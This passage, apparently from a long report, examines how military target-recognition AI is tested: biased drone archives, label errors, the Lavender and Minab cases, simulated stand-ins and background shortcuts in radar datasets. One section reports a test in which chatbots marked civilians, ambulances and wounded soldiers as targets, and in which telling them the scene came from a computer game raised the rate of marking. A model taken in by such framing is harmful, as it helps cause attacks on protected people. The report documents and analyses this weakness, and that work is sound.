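Even inside Ukraine, developers need data that fits the task. Another National Guard developer, "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that spotting a Shahed attack drone at long range differs from tracking a quadcopter at 200 metres, and that each scenario needs its own training and evaluation. A separate Ukrainian platform, Brave1 Dataroom, concentrates on aerial targets, with pictures taken by different sensors, at different times of day and in different weather, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

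One of the first British projects uses Ukrainian data and buried fibre-optic cables to detect intruders at military bases. The British government's announcement, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026), mentions protestors as well as hostile spies. Protestors at a British base will not move much like soldiers under fire, and the soil, traffic and wildlife will also differ from those in Ukraine. The developers may well benefit from training on Ukrainian data, but they will need recordings from British bases to find out whether the system works there.

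### The sorties that nobody saved

An archive can also misrepresent the war it comes from. Suppose a unit flies 100 attack sorties. The video is clear on 60 of them and spoiled by smoke, fog or interference on the other 40. The pilots hit the target on 45 of the clear sorties and 5 of the spoiled ones, and the unit saves only the video of hits. Its archive holds 50 recordings, and 90% of them are clear, compared with 60% of all the sorties.

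Take a model that recognises the target on 90% of clear sorties and 30% of spoiled ones. If the saved recordings are typical of their kind, its score on the archive is

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%.

Over all 100 sorties, it would be

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%.

Statisticians call this selection bias, or survivorship bias when the missing cases are the failures. A tester who knows from flight logs that 40% of sorties had a spoiled picture can reweight the score, but this corrects only part of the bias. The five spoiled recordings in the archive are probably the mildest ones, because the pilot could still see well enough to hit something. If the model recognises the target in 60% of these recordings, the reweighted score is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%, which is still 12 points too high.

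Jamming creates a less obvious gap in the data. A small attack drone usually sends its video by radio to the pilot, whose equipment records it. If the enemy jams the link, the video doesn't reach the recorder, even though the camera may still have a clear view. Yet a recognition model on board the drone is most useful when the link is jammed, and the British ministry particularly wants systems that keep working when communications fail. The flights missing from the data are also likely to be over the best-defended positions, where vehicles may be better hidden.

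It is not known how badly this affects the Ukrainian archives. A defence ministry official told UNITED24 Media that the ministry prioritises data with direct operational relevance, but it has not published its criteria, which could equally favour difficult footage or successful strikes. The footage includes drivers swerving and soldiers jumping to escape a drone, so it is not limited to easy targets. To measure the gap, units would have to record the weather, jamming and outcome of every sortie, including those that left no video.

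## Labels, ground truth and what counts as a correct answer

After a force shares its footage with testers, someone has to label what each picture shows. Testers often call the full set of labels "ground truth", but it can contain mistakes, which change a model's score.

### Known objects and analysts' judgements

The most reliable labels come from instrumented test ranges, where staff park a vehicle at a surveyed spot, record its type and heading, and then fly the sensor over it. The MSTAR researchers knew their vehicles' serial numbers, so nobody had to identify a tank from a blurry radar image. But a range can only supply vehicles that the testers have been able to obtain.

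Usually nobody knows for certain what combat footage shows. An analyst labels a vehicle "T-72" from the picture, perhaps with help from a sharper image or other intelligence. A score of 90% on such footage means the model agreed with the analysts 90% of the time. That may be good enough if the aim is to save analysts' time. But the test cannot show that a model is better than the analysts, because it counts every disagreement as the model's mistake.

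Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven's models roughly 60%. To calculate the 84%, the testers must have had a better source of truth than the analysts' own judgement, and the figure is only as reliable as that source. If analysts with this accuracy labelled a test set without such a source, a perfect model would score 84% on it.

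### The effect of wrong labels

Take a test with two classes, such as "military" and "civilian". Let a be the model's true accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong, and suppose that the model and the labellers make their mistakes independently. The test marks an answer as correct if the model and the label are both right, which happens in a(1 − e) of cases. It also does so if both are wrong, which happens in (1 − a)e of cases, because with only two classes the two wrong answers must be the same. Therefore

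measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a model's true accuracy is 95% and 10% of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 85.5% + 0.5% = 86%. A second model with a true accuracy of 90% would have a measured accuracy of 82%, so the wrong labels also reduce the measured gap between the two models from five percentage points to four.

Testers who know e, the share of labels that are wrong, can calculate the true accuracy as a = (measured accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e). The result is sensitive to e. A measured accuracy of 86% implies a true accuracy of 95% if 10% of the labels are wrong, but 90% if 5% are. To estimate e, testers could slip pictures from an instrumented range into the analysts' ordinary work and count the mistakes. This would probably underestimate e, because vehicles on a range are easier to see than vehicles in combat.

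Label errors distort test results more when targets are rare. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024), a paper on satellite mapping, simulates a model that is right 85% of the time for each class. If 1% of the images show a target and the labels are 86% accurate, the labellers will mark 14.7% of the images as targets, and about 94% of those will show no target. The model correctly ignores most of these, but the test counts each one as a missed target. The measured detection rate is therefore 19% instead of 85%.

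All of this changes if the model makes the same mistakes as the labellers. It often will, because the same people tend to label both the training and test images. Suppose analysts always mistake one type of self-propelled howitzer for a tank, and it appears in 10% of the images. The model learns from their labels to call it a tank. The test labels contain the same mistake, so a model that matches them perfectly scores 100% despite being wrong about 10% of the images. In one of the paper's simulations, based on published error rates for maps of water, shared errors raised the measured detection rate from 85% to nearly 89%, even though the labels were very good.

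A high score on analyst-labelled footage is therefore harder to interpret than a mediocre one. When the model and the analysts make mistakes independently, those mistakes usually lower the score, so a model that still does well is probably good. But mistakes they share raise the score, and the score alone doesn't show by how much. To find out, testers need labels from a different kind of source, such as soldiers who later reached the vehicle on foot.

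Letting a model draft the labels can create shared errors too. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, compared labellers who saw a suggested class for an object with labellers who did not. In some datasets, those who saw the suggestion were more likely to choose that class, though the effect was weak or absent in another. If analysts only correct a model's drafts, some of its mistakes are likely to remain in the test set and count as correct answers.

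### How often labellers disagree or miss things

Few measurements of label error in military imagery are public, but label error also occurs in civilian satellite mapping. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* collects several studies of expert image interpreters. When experts marked ponded water and slush on ice shelves, their average agreement was 78% for water and 71% for slush. In a patchy part of Amazonia, average agreement was 86%, ranging from 92.1% for primary forest to 48.8% for forest that had grown back. A single error rate for a whole dataset can therefore hide a class on which experts often disagree.

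Agreement between analysts does not guarantee that their labels are accurate. Two analysts who each independently mislabel 10% of the images in a two-class test will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. But if they learned the same wrong rule on the same course, they could agree on every image and still mislabel 10%.

Labellers of object-detection data also miss objects altogether. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled four civilian datasets of street scenes and everyday photographs, with at least 11 people judging each object. Their labels covered 5%, 9%, 40% and 60% more objects than the original ones. The 60% increase is partly due to regions that the original labellers had deliberately left out. Most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together. Wrong class names were rare by comparison.

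The pattern very likely holds for drone video too, since vehicles in drone and satellite images are often small and soldiers hide them, but the percentages don't carry over because these photographs were taken from the ground. Suppose 100 tanks appear in a set of images and the labellers mark the 80 that are easiest to see. The model finds 72 of the marked tanks and 4 of the 20 unmarked ones. Its measured detection rate is 72/80, or 90%, but its true rate is 76%. The test also counts the four unmarked tanks the model found as false alarms.

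Penquitt and colleagues found that relabelling changed the models' scores but left their ranking largely the same. A force can probably use an incomplete test set to choose the best of several models, but using it to predict how many tanks the chosen model will miss is much less safe.

Labelling rules sometimes leave objects out deliberately. The labellers for *xView* (2018), a large public set of satellite images with 60 classes of object, trained on correct and incorrect examples, worked at one facility and had their work checked repeatedly. They were also told to skip any object that was less than about 20% visible. That rule is sensible for consistency, but it means the test doesn't measure whether a model can find a truck almost completely covered by trees.

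### Who labelled Maven's images

Project Maven had trouble with labels from the start. Manson told The Wire China that its team first used volunteers from the military services, who were neither good enough nor consistent. Some became so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried a series of commercial firms with varying success, and Manson says labelling problems continue.

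CrowdFlower, later called Figure Eight, was an early firm that split work into small online tasks for people around the world. In October 2017 Google, then a Maven contractor, sent it overhead images and instructions for labelling them, according to The Intercept (2019). The workers did not know that the work was for Google or the military. Results improved over the following month as engineers wrote better guidelines. This suggests that unclear instructions caused some of the early problems, although workers who do not know what the labels are for will also struggle with cases the guidelines do not cover.

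Labelling has since become a large business. In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, or NGA (2024), invited bids for Sequoia, its largest labelling effort to date, under a contract worth up to $708 million over a maximum of seven years. NGA's *Contract Announcements* records that the contract went in September 2025 to Enabled Intelligence, the Virginia company that also sells labelled Ukrainian drone footage. The company said in GovConWire's *NGA Selects Enabled Intelligence to Provide AI/ML Data Labeling Service* that the work includes programmes linked to Maven.

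The agency can order work up to the ceiling but may spend less. A single contractor with one set of guidelines should be far more consistent than tired volunteers. But if its staff label both the training and the test images, the two sets of labels are more likely to share errors, so the agency would do well to have people outside the company label some of the test images.

### Lavender and the meaning of "operative"

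People disagree about how to define some categories, such as "militant", whereas people who disagree about whether a picture shows a T-72 can still agree on what a T-72 is. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes a system that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as their patterns of communication, and looked for them in the rest of the population.

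The officers said that about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. They found it was 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the system's lists. Officers said they were not required to examine the underlying intelligence, and for junior suspects they often checked only that the target was a man.

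Because the staff sampled only people the system had selected, the 90% measures precision and not how many militants the system missed. The sample of 300 people was large enough to estimate precision with a margin of error between three and four percentage points, but the estimate also depends on how the staff decided who was affiliated. The officers said that many of Lavender's mistakes involved a militant who had given his phone to a relative. Staff who relied on the same phone records could easily have repeated such a mistake and recorded the system as correct.

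The definition of the label matters even more. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as its own armed wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry in the training data. Nobody has published the actual breakdown, but suppose the staff checked 300 people and found 270 affiliated with Hamas, of whom 30 were police officers or rescue workers. The system would be 90% accurate at finding people affiliated with Hamas but only 80% accurate at finding its fighters.

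The same source said that this training made Lavender more likely to select civilians by mistake when the army applied it to the general population, where militants are also much rarer than in a list of suspects. One officer said that they also lowered the cut-off score on days when they ran short of targets, and attacked people with lower ratings. The system rated these people as less likely to be militants, so the 90% figure could not be assumed to apply to them.

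Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that an Israeli officer, in a 2023 presentation, described a tool that learns from a group of labelled suspects and a much larger group of unlabelled people. The organisation believes the tool is Lavender or something built on the same technology. If nobody has confirmed who in the larger group is a civilian, testers have no reliable set of non-targets on which to measure a false-alarm rate.

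The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian in April 2024 that the supposed system was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that analysts must verify each target independently. The 2023 presentation is hard to reconcile with the denial that any such prediction tool exists, but it does not establish how officers used the tool during the war. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the reported claims without access to the systems.

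### Labels that expire

A correct label can also become outdated before somebody uses it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 156 to at least 168, and more than 100 of the dead were children. The school building was once inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. A wall appeared between the school and the compound between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times.

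American officials told reporters that commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese broadcaster's summary of the American coverage. An intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but the analyst's software was not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

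This is concept shift, but it is milder than when a headquarters becomes a clinic and looks identical from above, because here a recent photograph would have helped.

Nobody has shown that a recognition model was at fault. Air Force Times reports that Maven Smart System used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets, but the published accounts trace the error to the old record. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The over-reliance seems to refer at least partly to what people expected of the software. CCTV's summary says that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated information, while Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

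These accounts come largely from unnamed officials. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had still not ordered the usual intelligence review. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

An outdated record would also make a test inaccurate. If testers labelled recent pictures of Minab from the target database, they would mark a model wrong for recognising the school and right for reporting a military building. Even if only 2% of sites switched between military and civilian use each year, and none switched back, about 13% of the labels would be wrong after seven years, and a model with a true accuracy of 95% would score 83%. Testers can limit these errors by recording when somebody last checked each label, as well as when the picture was taken.

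## Stand-ins for enemy equipment

Testers often have no usable images of an enemy's newest equipment, because nobody has taken any or because existing images are too secret to share. They then use surrogate targets, which are real, physical or simulated stand-ins for equipment they cannot obtain.

### What each kind of stand-in gets right

The best stand-in is a real example of the equipment, captured in battle or bought from a country that uses it. It has the right shape and materials and, if it still runs, the right heat and movement. A captured tank that has to be towed lacks the engine heat that a thermal camera would detect from a working one. A force may also get only one example, which may be an export version or have parts missing.

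Friendly vehicles are much easier to get than enemy ones. Like a T-72, an American M1 tank has tracks, a turret and a long gun, and it moves over rough ground in a similar way. However, its hull is about a metre longer, and its exhaust comes out at the back instead of on the left side, so the hot spot in a thermal image is in the wrong place. Its radar echo differs too, because the echo depends on the exact angles between metal surfaces.

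Workshops can disguise a friendly vehicle with panels or build a mock-up out of wood or fibreglass. This may be good enough for a camera, but radar largely passes through these materials and reflects off whatever metal is behind them. Builders can add heaters and metal reflectors if they know how hot the real vehicle gets and which parts of it reflect radar.

Physical models suit indoor radar work. *Military Ground Targets Database (MGTD) for SAR ATR* (Balleri, Aouf and colleagues, 2019) describes radar images of model military vehicles recorded as they rotated on a turntable. If a model is smaller than the real vehicle, the radar's wavelength has to shrink in proportion, so a one-tenth-scale model needs a wavelength of 3 millimetres to imitate MSTAR's 3 centimetres. Even then, paint and rubber may reflect the shorter waves differently. Small objects also heat and cool faster than large ones,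 and a turntable does not reproduce driving.

A radar simulator calculates how radar waves bounce off a three-dimensional computer model of the vehicle. Testers can turn the model to any heading and open any hatch. However, they need a separate simulation for heat, and the model moves only as they specify.

Generative AI models imitate example images without calculating the physics, so their pictures can look convincing even though the wheels may be the wrong distance apart. Researchers have also used generative models to make simulated radar images look more realistic. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) notes that recognition models trained on such images reached almost 95% accuracy. But the method needs real images to learn from, and it could not improve images of vehicle types missing from its training data, so it is little help with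 a vehicle that nobody has measured.

### What "threat-representative" means

Testers call a stand-in "threat-representative" if it is close enough to the enemy's equipment for the purpose of the test. The claim applies to a particular feature and sensor, so a mock-up may be threat-representative for a daylight camera at three kilometres but not for a thermal camera at the same distance. To support the claim, testers have to measure the same feature on the real object and the stand-in, and show that any difference is too small to change a model's output.

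If nobody has measured the real object, testers need a stand-in but lack the measurements that would show whether it is good enough. Partial information helps with some features. Photographs of a military parade can confirm the length of a missile launcher, but not how it appears on radar.

A force can get a rough estimate of how well a model trained on simulated images will recognize an enemy tank by trying the same method on a tank it owns. Engineers simulate their own tank, train a model only on the simulated images, and test it on real ones. The loss of accuracy between simulated and real images is a rough guide to the loss to expect with the enemy's tank. The engineers should build the simulation from the kind of photographs they have of the enemy's tank and ignore their own blueprints, which would make it much more accurate than their simulation of the enemy's tank.

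### Training on simulated images and testing on real ones

In 2019 Lewis and colleagues published SAMPLE, a dataset from the Air Force Research Laboratory that pairs real radar images with simulated images of the same vehicle from the same angle. The public part has 1,345 pairs and covers ten vehicle types, five of them American. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* explains how the team used photographs from the original data collection to match the position of doors, hatches and equipment, and checked details as small as the radar's wavelength. The simulated scenes still differ from the real ones because the ground is flat and has no rocks or plants, and the computer models have no dents or dirt.

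*Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich et al., 2021) trained neural networks only on SAMPLE's simulated images and tested them on the real ones. A plain network was right 64% of the time. The researchers then tried techniques that discourage a network from relying on fine details. Adding random noise to the images and using both dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and label smoothing (training the network to be less certain) raised accuracy to 91%. Averaging the answers of several networks raised it to almost 95%.

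These results were impressive, but SAMPLE made the task easier than it would be in an operation. The computer models copied the same vehicles that appeared in the test. The images covered only 70 of the 360 degrees from which a vehicle can be viewed. SAMPLE also shifted each real image to line the vehicle up with its simulated counterpart, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is.

Camus and colleagues removed these advantages in their 2022 study. They downloaded one computer model of each of the ten MSTAR vehicle types from the internet, simulated it from every direction, and tested on real MSTAR images. The downloaded bulldozer was 30 centimetres too long and had its blade raised, while the real one's was on the ground. The downloaded truck was 40 centimetres too long and lacked a winch. Camus and colleagues also tried shifting the training images at random, so that a network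 could not rely on the vehicle's exact position. The table compares three of the methods. Adversarial training changes each training image slightly in whatever way most confuses the network.

| Training method | SAMPLE | Downloaded models | Downloaded models with random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 64% | 24% | 43% |
| Noise, dropout and label smoothing | 91% | 20% | 31% |
| Adversarial training | 77% | 27% | 54% |

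Guessing would give about 10%. The method that did best on SAMPLE did worse than the plain network when the computer models were inaccurate, so a force that used SAMPLE to choose a method would have chosen poorly for vehicles it knew only from photographs. Training results would not have revealed the problem, since all the networks learned the simulated images well. The researchers could detect the failure only because they had real images.

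The downloaded models appear to have been detailed enough to learn from, since the researchers reached 75% with them by combining adversarial training with random changes to the background, noise, resolution and position. They also made SAMPLE slightly harder by undoing the alignment and adding other variants of the T-72 and BMP-2. The approach that had scored almost 95% fell to 66% on this version, according to Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*.

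### The gap in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 study, funded by the French defence ministry, compared two simulators using the same downloaded models. One searches a vehicle for shapes that produce strong echoes, such as flat plates and corners, and the other traces rays as they bounce. Networks trained on their images scored 80.6% and 86.4% respectively on real MSTAR images, so changing only the simulator changed the score by almost six percentage points. Training on both sets gave 87.9%.

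In many of the remaining errors, the networks confused similar tanks. They labelled 20% of the T-72 images as T-62s. If both count as "main battle tank", accuracy rises to 92%, so the gap matters less to a commander who only needs to know whether tanks are present.

Camus and colleagues obtained similar results with different vehicles and a different radar. In that trial, the team that made the simulated images and trained the networks never saw the test images. The results strongly support the method because the team could not have tuned it to those images.

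The ground under the vehicle also matters, because radar waves bounce between the two. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, by Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), training on images simulated without these bounces gave 77.9% on MSTAR. Adding flat ground gave 79.4%, and each of nine kinds of rough ground gave between 82.3% and 86.4%. A team without real images could not have known which ground would work best, but it could have trained on a mixture of all nine, which gave 86.5%, or 87% when the researchers averaged five networks.

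The researchers also used simulated images to test the networks trained on the mixture, and the average score was 93.6%. They had distorted these images to imitate the difference between simulation and reality, but the test was still too easy. A tester who had only the simulated images would have expected an error rate of about 6%, about half the real rate of 13%.

Networks trained on real MSTAR images score above 99%, so the gap is about 12 points. This comparison is slightly biased against simulation, because the real training images show the same individual vehicles as the test images. A network trained on real images of other T-72s would be a better comparison. On the other hand, good computer models of a T-72 are easy to find online, which is probably not true of a new Chinese launcher.

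Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. The 2026 study produced 21,600 images in about seven minutes on a single graphics card.

### Chatbots on a generated battlefield

Generated images also let testers study scenes that they could not stage, such as medics treating the wounded in front of an attack drone. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by the American evaluation company Vals AI, describes a test of whether 14 general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, would refuse to help select targets. The company built a three-dimensional scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics, and placed almost 200 camera views in it. The models had to draw boxes around military targets. Most of the drone images were generated,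 but some tests used real footage.

*AI Against the Rules of War* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses and GPT-6 Astra in 6%. When the researchers told the models that the scene was from a computer game, the rate rose to 75% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 92% for GPT-6 Astra. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a rise from 36% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or wounded.

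These percentages mainly measure how often the models answer rather than refuse. A response contains "at least one target" whether it marks only a tank or only an ambulance, so the percentages do not show which model is better at telling the two apart. Vals AI says it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy.

The generated scenes help in measuring accuracy because their designers know exactly where they put the medics. But a generated medic may be easier or harder to recognise than a real one in blurred, shaky drone video, so models may mark medics at a different rate in the field.

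A model may also detect that an image is artificial. GPT-6 Astra behaved very differently when told it was looking at a game, so it might also answer more freely when an image looks like one. Tests with generated images would then overstate how readily the model marks targets in real footage. Testers could check for this by generating copies of real scenes and giving the model both versions with the same prompt.

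The game prompt is more relevant to field use, because anyone using a chatbot in a war can type the same words. It is good evidence that these models' refusals are easy to get around, but it is of very little use for judging a purpose-built detector, which takes no prompt and cannot refuse.

The study also used real satellite images of Minab from before the strike on the school there. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports 32 trials in each condition. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of trials without the game prompt and 72% with it, a difference of one trial. Three OpenAI models never marked it without the prompt but marked it in 28% to 41% of trials with it. Because the images are real, these results are better evidence about recognition than results from the generated scenes. Still, 32 trials on one school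 show how consistently a model answers about that school. A tester would need images of many schools to estimate an error rate for schools in general.

EconoTimes adds that Vals AI considered general-purpose models impractical for live targeting because of delays and limited computing power on board. The company was more concerned that people would use the models to label battlefield footage for training other systems. If a chatbot marked ambulances as targets, the mistake could end up in both the training and the test labels.

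### When the model learns the stand-in

Stand-ins are worth using despite these problems. Repeating the experiment on rough ground with real equipment would have required ten vehicles, nine fields and many radar flights. Simulation also lets testers examine conditions they may never manage to film, such as the few minutes when a launcher has its missile raised.

The greatest danger comes from using real images for one side's equipment and simulated images for the other's. Suppose a force has 1,000 real radar images of its own tanks and 1,000 simulated images of the enemy's. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes that the uniform simulated ground in the SAMPLE dataset looks noticeably different from real ground. A network could learn to separate the two groups by the ground alone and score 100% on held-out images from the same collection. In the field, all the images are real, so the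 network would label every enemy tank as friendly.

To prevent this, the force can simulate its own tanks too, so that a simulated background no longer indicates an enemy tank. The force also needs to test the network on real images of a vehicle that appeared in the training data only in simulation.

The 2025 study by Camus and colleagues suggests that real images are more useful for adjusting a simulation and checking the trained model than for training it. A programme with only 40 images of a new launcher could therefore train on simulated images and keep all 40 for the test. If the model recognised the launcher in 35 of them, or about 88%, the standard error would be about five percentage points. If engineers used any of the 40 to adjust the simulation, they would have to leave those images out of the test.

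## Models that recognise the background instead of the target

In a much-repeated story, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network sorted its test photographs perfectly, then failed on a new batch. The original photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story illustrates a background shortcut, where a model identifies an object by the scene around it instead of by the object itself.

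The tank story probably never happened. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no primary source for any of them. The versions contradict each other on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood, and on whether the clue was the clouds, the time of day or how the film was developed. The earliest printed version in the collection dates from 1992, when Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus retold the story without that word in a book the same year.

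Two parts of the background are better documented. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in a 2013 email that he had heard a talk about such a network some fifty years earlier, and had suggested from the audience that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. There is no evidence that anyone checked. Branwen thinks Fredkin was asking about Kanal's project, and that his question was later retold as fact. This is plausible, but Fredkin's email doesn't name the speaker.

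Branwen accepts that models can learn the wrong clue but thinks the story exaggerates the danger. Developers now vary the brightness of their training images, and they usually start from a network already trained on photographs from many places and cameras. In one of the real cases on Branwen's list, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had students photograph 54 kinds of insect in alcohol, one box at a time, with one kind in each box. Different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days, and the network learned to identify the insects from the bubbles. A crew collects data in much the same way when it parks a tank in a field, flies a radar around it and then moves on to the next vehicle.

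### The ground around the MSTAR vehicles

Radar engineers call echoes from the ground and plants around a target "clutter". *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) notes that in MSTAR, all the images of a vehicle type often share the same background. The backgrounds were all flat, grassy fields, but the height, density and moisture of grass affect how strongly it reflects radar, according to *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023). A network can therefore learn which clutter goes with which vehicle, and the test images will contain similar clutter.

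Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods got high MSTAR scores by exploiting this shared clutter. They warned against expecting similar results in real conditions. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, repeated the test with ConvNeXt, a modern network that had first trained on ordinary photographs. The experiment compared four kinds of input:

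- The full image, 128 pixels on each side.
- The background only, with a square over the vehicle blanked out.
- The target only, with everything outside the square blanked out.
- The mask position only, which is a map of where the square lies, with no radar image at all.

Shaya used the last input to check whether a vehicle's position in the picture reveals its type. The square is the same size for every vehicle in a test, so it can't reveal the vehicle's size. Shaya trained separate networks for each input, masked the test images the same way as the training images, and averaged the results of three runs.

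The network still named the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time when the central 96 by 96 pixels of each MSTAR image were blanked out, leaving only a frame 16 pixels wide. Guessing would give 10%. When only the central 64 by 64 pixels were blanked out, accuracy was 74.9%. Since removing the additional ground close to the vehicle made almost no difference, the information that identifies the vehicle must be spread through the background clutter.

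This result shows that the background contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles, but not how much a network uses the background when the vehicle is also in the image. A network given only the central 64-pixel square scored 98.5%, against 99.1% for the full image, so a network given the full image could in principle ignore everything outside that square and score almost as well.

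Other experiments suggest that networks do use the background clutter. Shaya cites an experiment in which Belloni and colleagues removed the clutter from the test images of a classifier that had been 98% accurate. Accuracy fell to 33%, almost as low as when they removed the target (27%). Part of that fall probably came from the blank surroundings, which were unlike anything in the training data. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the clutter with clutter from elsewhere, and accuracy still fell to between 50% and 60%.

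Li and colleagues estimated how much each part of the image contributed to the answer. They divided MSTAR images into target (t), radar shadow (s) and clutter (c), and replaced these regions with faint noise in every combination. For each combination they recorded v, the score the network gave to the correct vehicle type. The contribution of the clutter is then

⅓[v(c) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(c,t) − v(t)] + ⅙[v(c,s) − v(s)] + ⅓[v(c,t,s) − v(t,s)].

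The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, measures the clutter's contribution. It averages the effect of adding the clutter over every order in which the three regions could be added. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total. The share was highest for a small version of ConvNeXt, which was right on 98% of the test images even though the target contributed only 27% of the total.

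The researchers then adjusted the clutter so that its brightness relative to the target no longer differed systematically between vehicle types. This reduced the clutter's contribution, but the larger networks still used its texture. Correcting for brightness is therefore not enough for MSTAR, although it would have been enough for the network in the tank story.

A shared background doesn't always raise the test score. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) found that two older networks became less accurate on MSTAR as the images included more of the background. A test score alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether a network is using the background, or whether the background is helping it.

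### A benchmark with five scenes

An obvious remedy is to record each vehicle in several places. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, describe a dataset from China's National University of Defense Technology that they hope will replace MSTAR. They flew a drone-mounted radar over 40 types of civilian car, bus, truck and special-purpose vehicle. The vehicles stood in a city, at a factory, in woodland, on sandstone and on bare soil, though only 11 of the types appear in the woodland and bare-soil images. The radar pointed down at four angles, from 15 to 60 degrees, and used two wavelength bands. The project lasted nearly two years, including six months to collect the images and about four to label them.

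The dataset's standard test splits the images at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, so every scene appears in both parts. A harder test uses the sandstone and bare soil scenes for training and the city, factory and woodland scenes for testing. The table gives Shaya's results with ConvNeXt on both datasets, in per cent. The last two columns are for networks trained only on sandstone and bare soil.

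| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | Held-back images, training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Target only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Mask position only | not needed | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Guessing | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Recording in five scenes did not remove the shortcut. On the random split, the network identified 63.3% of the vehicles even though they were masked, about 25 times the rate expected from guessing. The position of the mask explains very little of this accuracy.

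In the new scenes, hiding the background raised accuracy from 22.8% on full images to 30.8%, with a gain in each of the three scenes. Liu and colleagues had already reported scores between 12.9% and 33.6% on this test for networks that use magnitude images, which record the strength of the radar echo but not its phase. They suspected interference from the background, which Shaya's comparison measures directly. The network that reached 33.6% had also been trained to outline the vehicle, which may have helped it separate the vehicle from its surroundings.

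However, the background explains only part of the loss. Even the networks given the "target only" images fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. In the city and the factory, buildings can block the radar's view of a vehicle, and in woodland the echoes from nearby trees can overlap with the vehicle's own. But the "target only" images still contain a lot of ground. The square was 80 pixels wide, while the typical box around a vehicle was 45 by 45 pixels, so about two-thirds of the square was not vehicle. The gain of eight points therefore probably understates the harm from the background, though nobody knows by how much.

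A model is sometimes right to use the background. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* discusses a skin-cancer classifier that responds to the purple ink that doctors mark suspicious moles with. The ink is a useful clue as long as doctors keep using it the same way. Similarly, a truck parked beside a missile shelter is more likely to be a launcher, and a human analyst would take that into account. But there is no such reason to associate a T-62 with the patch of grass where an American test crew parked it.

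### A radar foundation model

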